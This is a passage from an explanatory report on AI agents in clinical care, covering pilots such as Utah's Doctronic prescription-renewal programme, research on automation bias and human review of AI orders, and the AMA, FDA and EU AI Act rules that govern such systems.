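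Doctors' impressions of how much time they saved may be unreliable. Nearly a third thought they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but the median time before the pilot was only 10.7 minutes. It fell to 7.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The safety ratings came from the same doctors, so they should also be treated with caution.

A pilot like this can show that doctors will use a tool and what kinds of mistakes it makes, but showing that it makes patients safer requires a comparison with summaries written by doctors alone. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' summaries with those of a different system in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. The model's summaries needed less editing than the doctors' to approach a set standard, but they contained more invented statements.

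In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported a larger study with a comparison group. It tested AI Consult, which checks a clinician's decisions during a visit and warns the clinician if it finds a problem. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' self-reported recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI supplied the model and helped write the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable. AI Consult is also less risky than the potassium agent, because it comments on a person's decision and can't place an order.

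### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that Doctronic's AI system could renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy terms, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The patient proves their identity and names the drug. The system checks the earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and either proposes a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs and can't start a patient on a new one or change a dose.

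Doctronic plans to phase out doctors' advance approval of prescription renewals. According to Healthesystems, doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second stage. The Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) says that doctors were still approving every renewal in October.

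Utah published results for the first five months as percentages, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. For every 1,000 requests, they amount to this:

| What the system did | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed a renewal | 720 | 655 | 65, wanting more information first |
| Referred the case to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87, finding the system too cautious |

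Doctors agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals. A second doctor reviewed only the disputed ones, which raised the share approved by at least one doctor to 97%. A second review of the other 655 would probably have produced some new objections, so the 97% probably overstates doctors' agreement with the proposals.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if a fact was missing, they and the AI could agree on the wrong answer. The ACP, a physicians' association, objects that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't by itself establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

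The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the system works from a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A full patient record might also show new kidney disease, a pregnancy, or a doctor's decision last week to stop the drug. The system also can't take measurements. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that, unlike a pharmacist, it can't check the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

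The state responds that pharmacists and doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information than Doctronic has. Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill based on what the pharmacy has on file, and doctors who cover for colleagues approve requests from a queue with little individual review. The comparison is reasonable, but the state also concedes in the memorandum that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full record, partly because a strict rule might shut out the roughly 22% of adults in Utah who have no primary care provider.

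The memorandum calls for stricter terms on some drugs. Doctronic should drop flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and ask about bleeding before it renews a blood thinner. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can lower potassium, it should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious harm and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Even if none of the first 250 patients suffered serious harm, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 1.2% for the rate of such harm. The contract requires Doctronic to report harm that it becomes aware of, but a patient who is hospitalized may never tell the company.

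HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a further step in Utah, where an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne creams and gels to new patients since October. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then spot-checks at least 10% each month. If 10 out of 10,000 prescriptions are harmful, a 10% sample has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing them all, and when it does include one, the patient already has the drug. This risk may be acceptable for an acne cream that might cause redness, but not for a blood thinner.

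The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. Nolla met the board before launching, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

### Systems that act on sensor readings

Automated insulin pumps are probably the best-tested devices that act on sensor readings without human approval. They use conventional control software, not a language model. A glucose sensor under the skin sends a reading every few minutes, and the software adjusts the insulin dose.

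In 2019, Brown and colleagues published a six-month randomised trial of one such system in 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Patients with the automated system increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%. A control group, who used a glucose sensor but set their own insulin, stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The US National Institutes of Health funded the trial, though the manufacturer supplied equipment. Because the trial had a control group, we can credit the improvement to the system with much more confidence than we can for the fall in burnout at Stanford.

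The pump has an easier task than most agents because it controls one drug and the next reading soon shows whether the last dose was right. The potassium agent may have to wait until the next morning for that feedback.

Independent testing can also contradict a supplier's claims. Many American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic that monitors vital signs and other records for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and reported in 2021 that it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. It was considerably worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from other patients than Epic had reported.

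In industry, most published figures come from the companies involved. Google first used an AI system to recommend cooling settings to its data centre operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so in 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which the local control software checked against safety limits. Operators could take over at any time but no longer approved each change. Google reported energy savings of about 30%.

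Independent results are hard to find for language-model agents that monitor equipment and act on what they detect. The benchmark scores for maintenance agents come from test cases, and nobody knows how well those scores predict performance in a working plant.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

In most of these medical programmes, a person is supposed to catch the system's errors. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since long before language models. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence against it.

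In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that usually gave good advice. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, these students followed it about 65% of the time, although they could see gauges that contradicted it and had been told the gauges were always right.

Experts do better, but by less than one would hope. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

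| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. An agent that performs well in its first weeks on a ward could have the same effect on staff.

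An explanation may not help the reviewer much. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When an image highlighting what the model had relied on accompanied the advice, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Language-model judges also gained little from reading an agent's reasoning.

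People can also ignore a machine when it is right. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which were irrelevant to the patient.

Computer advice that is sometimes wrong can still do more good than harm. Goddard and colleagues (2014) gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing cases and let them revise their answers after seeing a computer's advice, some of it wrong. The doctors changed a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%.

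There is also strong evidence that a well-placed reviewer prevents harm. In 1999, Leape and colleagues reported that preventable injuries from drug orders fell from 10.4 to 3.5 per 1,000 patient-days when a pharmacist joined the daily rounds in a Boston intensive care unit. Doctors had written those orders, so the study doesn't show how well pharmacists catch an AI's mistakes. But it suggests that review works when the reviewer, like this pharmacist, knows the patients and can object while the doctor is still deciding.

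Pharmacists who approve an agent's orders from a list have a much harder job. If the agent drafts 300 orders a day, approving them at 15 seconds each takes 75 minutes. Opening the chart and finding the newest result might take two minutes per order, or ten hours in total. If the hospital sets aside only 75 minutes, the pharmacist will check the approval screen but not the charts. epocrates reports a similar warning from the Stanford researchers that the benefit of their drafts could disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients.

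Reviewers also get worse as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. If reviewers of orders behaved in the same way, review would have this effect:

| Orders the agent gets wrong | Errors the reviewer misses | Wrong orders after review |
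|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% |

The better agent makes a tenth as many mistakes as the other, but patients receive about a fifth as many wrong orders because pharmacists catch a smaller share of its mistakes. It is still safer, but a hospital that assumed its pharmacists would always catch the same share would overestimate how safe the agent is.

Airports help security staff stay alert by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays they examine. A hospital could similarly plant wrong orders in the approval queue, with a block to keep them from reaching a patient. It would then know how many of the planted errors its reviewers catch, and the reviewers would see errors often enough to stay alert.

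### The American Medical Association's framework

On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur lists the framework's four topics in a summary for lawyers. The last column here shows how they apply to the potassium agent.

| Topic | What the AMA asks | Possible answer for the potassium agent |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What does the AI do, for whom and where? | Drafts orders for potassium tablets for adults on one ward |
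| Evidence and risk | What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? | Tests on that ward's patients; an overdose could stop the heart |
| Authority and oversight | What may it do, and under what conditions? | Orders up to 40 mEq, once a pharmacist approves |
| Accountability | Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes? | The hospital for the dosing rule, the supplier for changes to the model |

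The AMA wants providers to reassess evidence and authority regularly, so an agent could gain independence by performing well or lose it after its model changes. This fits the idea of a safety case, but the framework isn't binding, and Kallur's summary gives no error rate an agent would have to meet.

The AMA would assign responsibility according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A pharmacist who sees only "40 mEq" from an opaque system and has 15 seconds knows little about the risks and can do little to prevent harm, so it would be unfair to put most of the blame on them. Suppliers may also try to avoid responsibility. Doctronic's published terms said that the company couldn't be liable for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's memorandum proposes removing the malpractice clause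 and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

### The US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about patients or general medical knowledge, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

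The last condition makes the exemption depend partly on what the software shows its user. The potassium agent could plausibly qualify if it drafts an order and shows the pharmacist the latest level, the threshold and the dosing rule, but probably not if it shows only a dose. An agent that places the order itself does more than recommend, and a module that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to be more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation, but the four conditions remain in the law.

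Doctronic's system deals directly with patients, so the exemption for advice to professionals doesn't seem to apply. But the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of AP's reporting, adds that the FDA says it has not authorised any AI chatbot. For now, the state is therefore the main regulator of a system that could soon renew prescriptions by itself.

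If a product combines a device function with other software, the FDA reviews the device function and considers the other software only for its effect on that function. A supplier can also ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes, which helps if the supplier intends to retrain a model. Such a plan helps less when an agent depends on another company's language model, because the supplier can't predict how that model will change.

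### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include medical software that needs an outside assessment under EU device law, systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

A high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its life so that people can trace situations in which it posed a risk. The supplier and the organisation that uses the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months could be too short if a patient's injury is discovered a year later, though other laws may require hospitals to keep records longer.

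The transparency duty requires a system to be clear enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limits and known risks. The duty doesn't require a supplier to explain how a language model arrived at a particular dose.

The Act requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But the Act doesn't specify how many errors these people have to catch or how much time they should have, so a hospital might formally comply even if its pharmacist approves four orders a minute.

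None of these duties applies yet to medical agents. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly stay exempt until their design changes significantly. EU device law applies in the meantime.

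### Modules and whole systems

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluation has to move from single models to the reliability of the integrated system. The rules do this to different degrees:

| Rule | What it covers | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| AMA framework | A clinical function, whichever modules carry it out | Whole system, but voluntary |
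| FDA device rules | Each software function that counts as a device | Often a single module |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | The system that a supplier sells for a stated purpose | Whole system |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The documents that a model's maker gives to companies that build on it | The language model alone |
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | The renewal service, from the patient's request to the pharmacy | Whole service, in one state |

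Suppose a hospital buys an X-ray module with FDA authorisation and connects it to a planner that doesn't count as a device. The FDA has reviewed how well the module reads images, but perhaps nobody has tested what the planner does with an uncertain finding. Under the EU Act, a hospital that turned a general-purpose system into a high-risk one in this way could take on the supplier's duties, including keeping logs. The Act doesn't explicitly require those logs to include every message between modules. If some messages are missing, an investigator might be able to tell that the agent ordered the wrong treatment but not whether the X-ray module or the planner caused the error.
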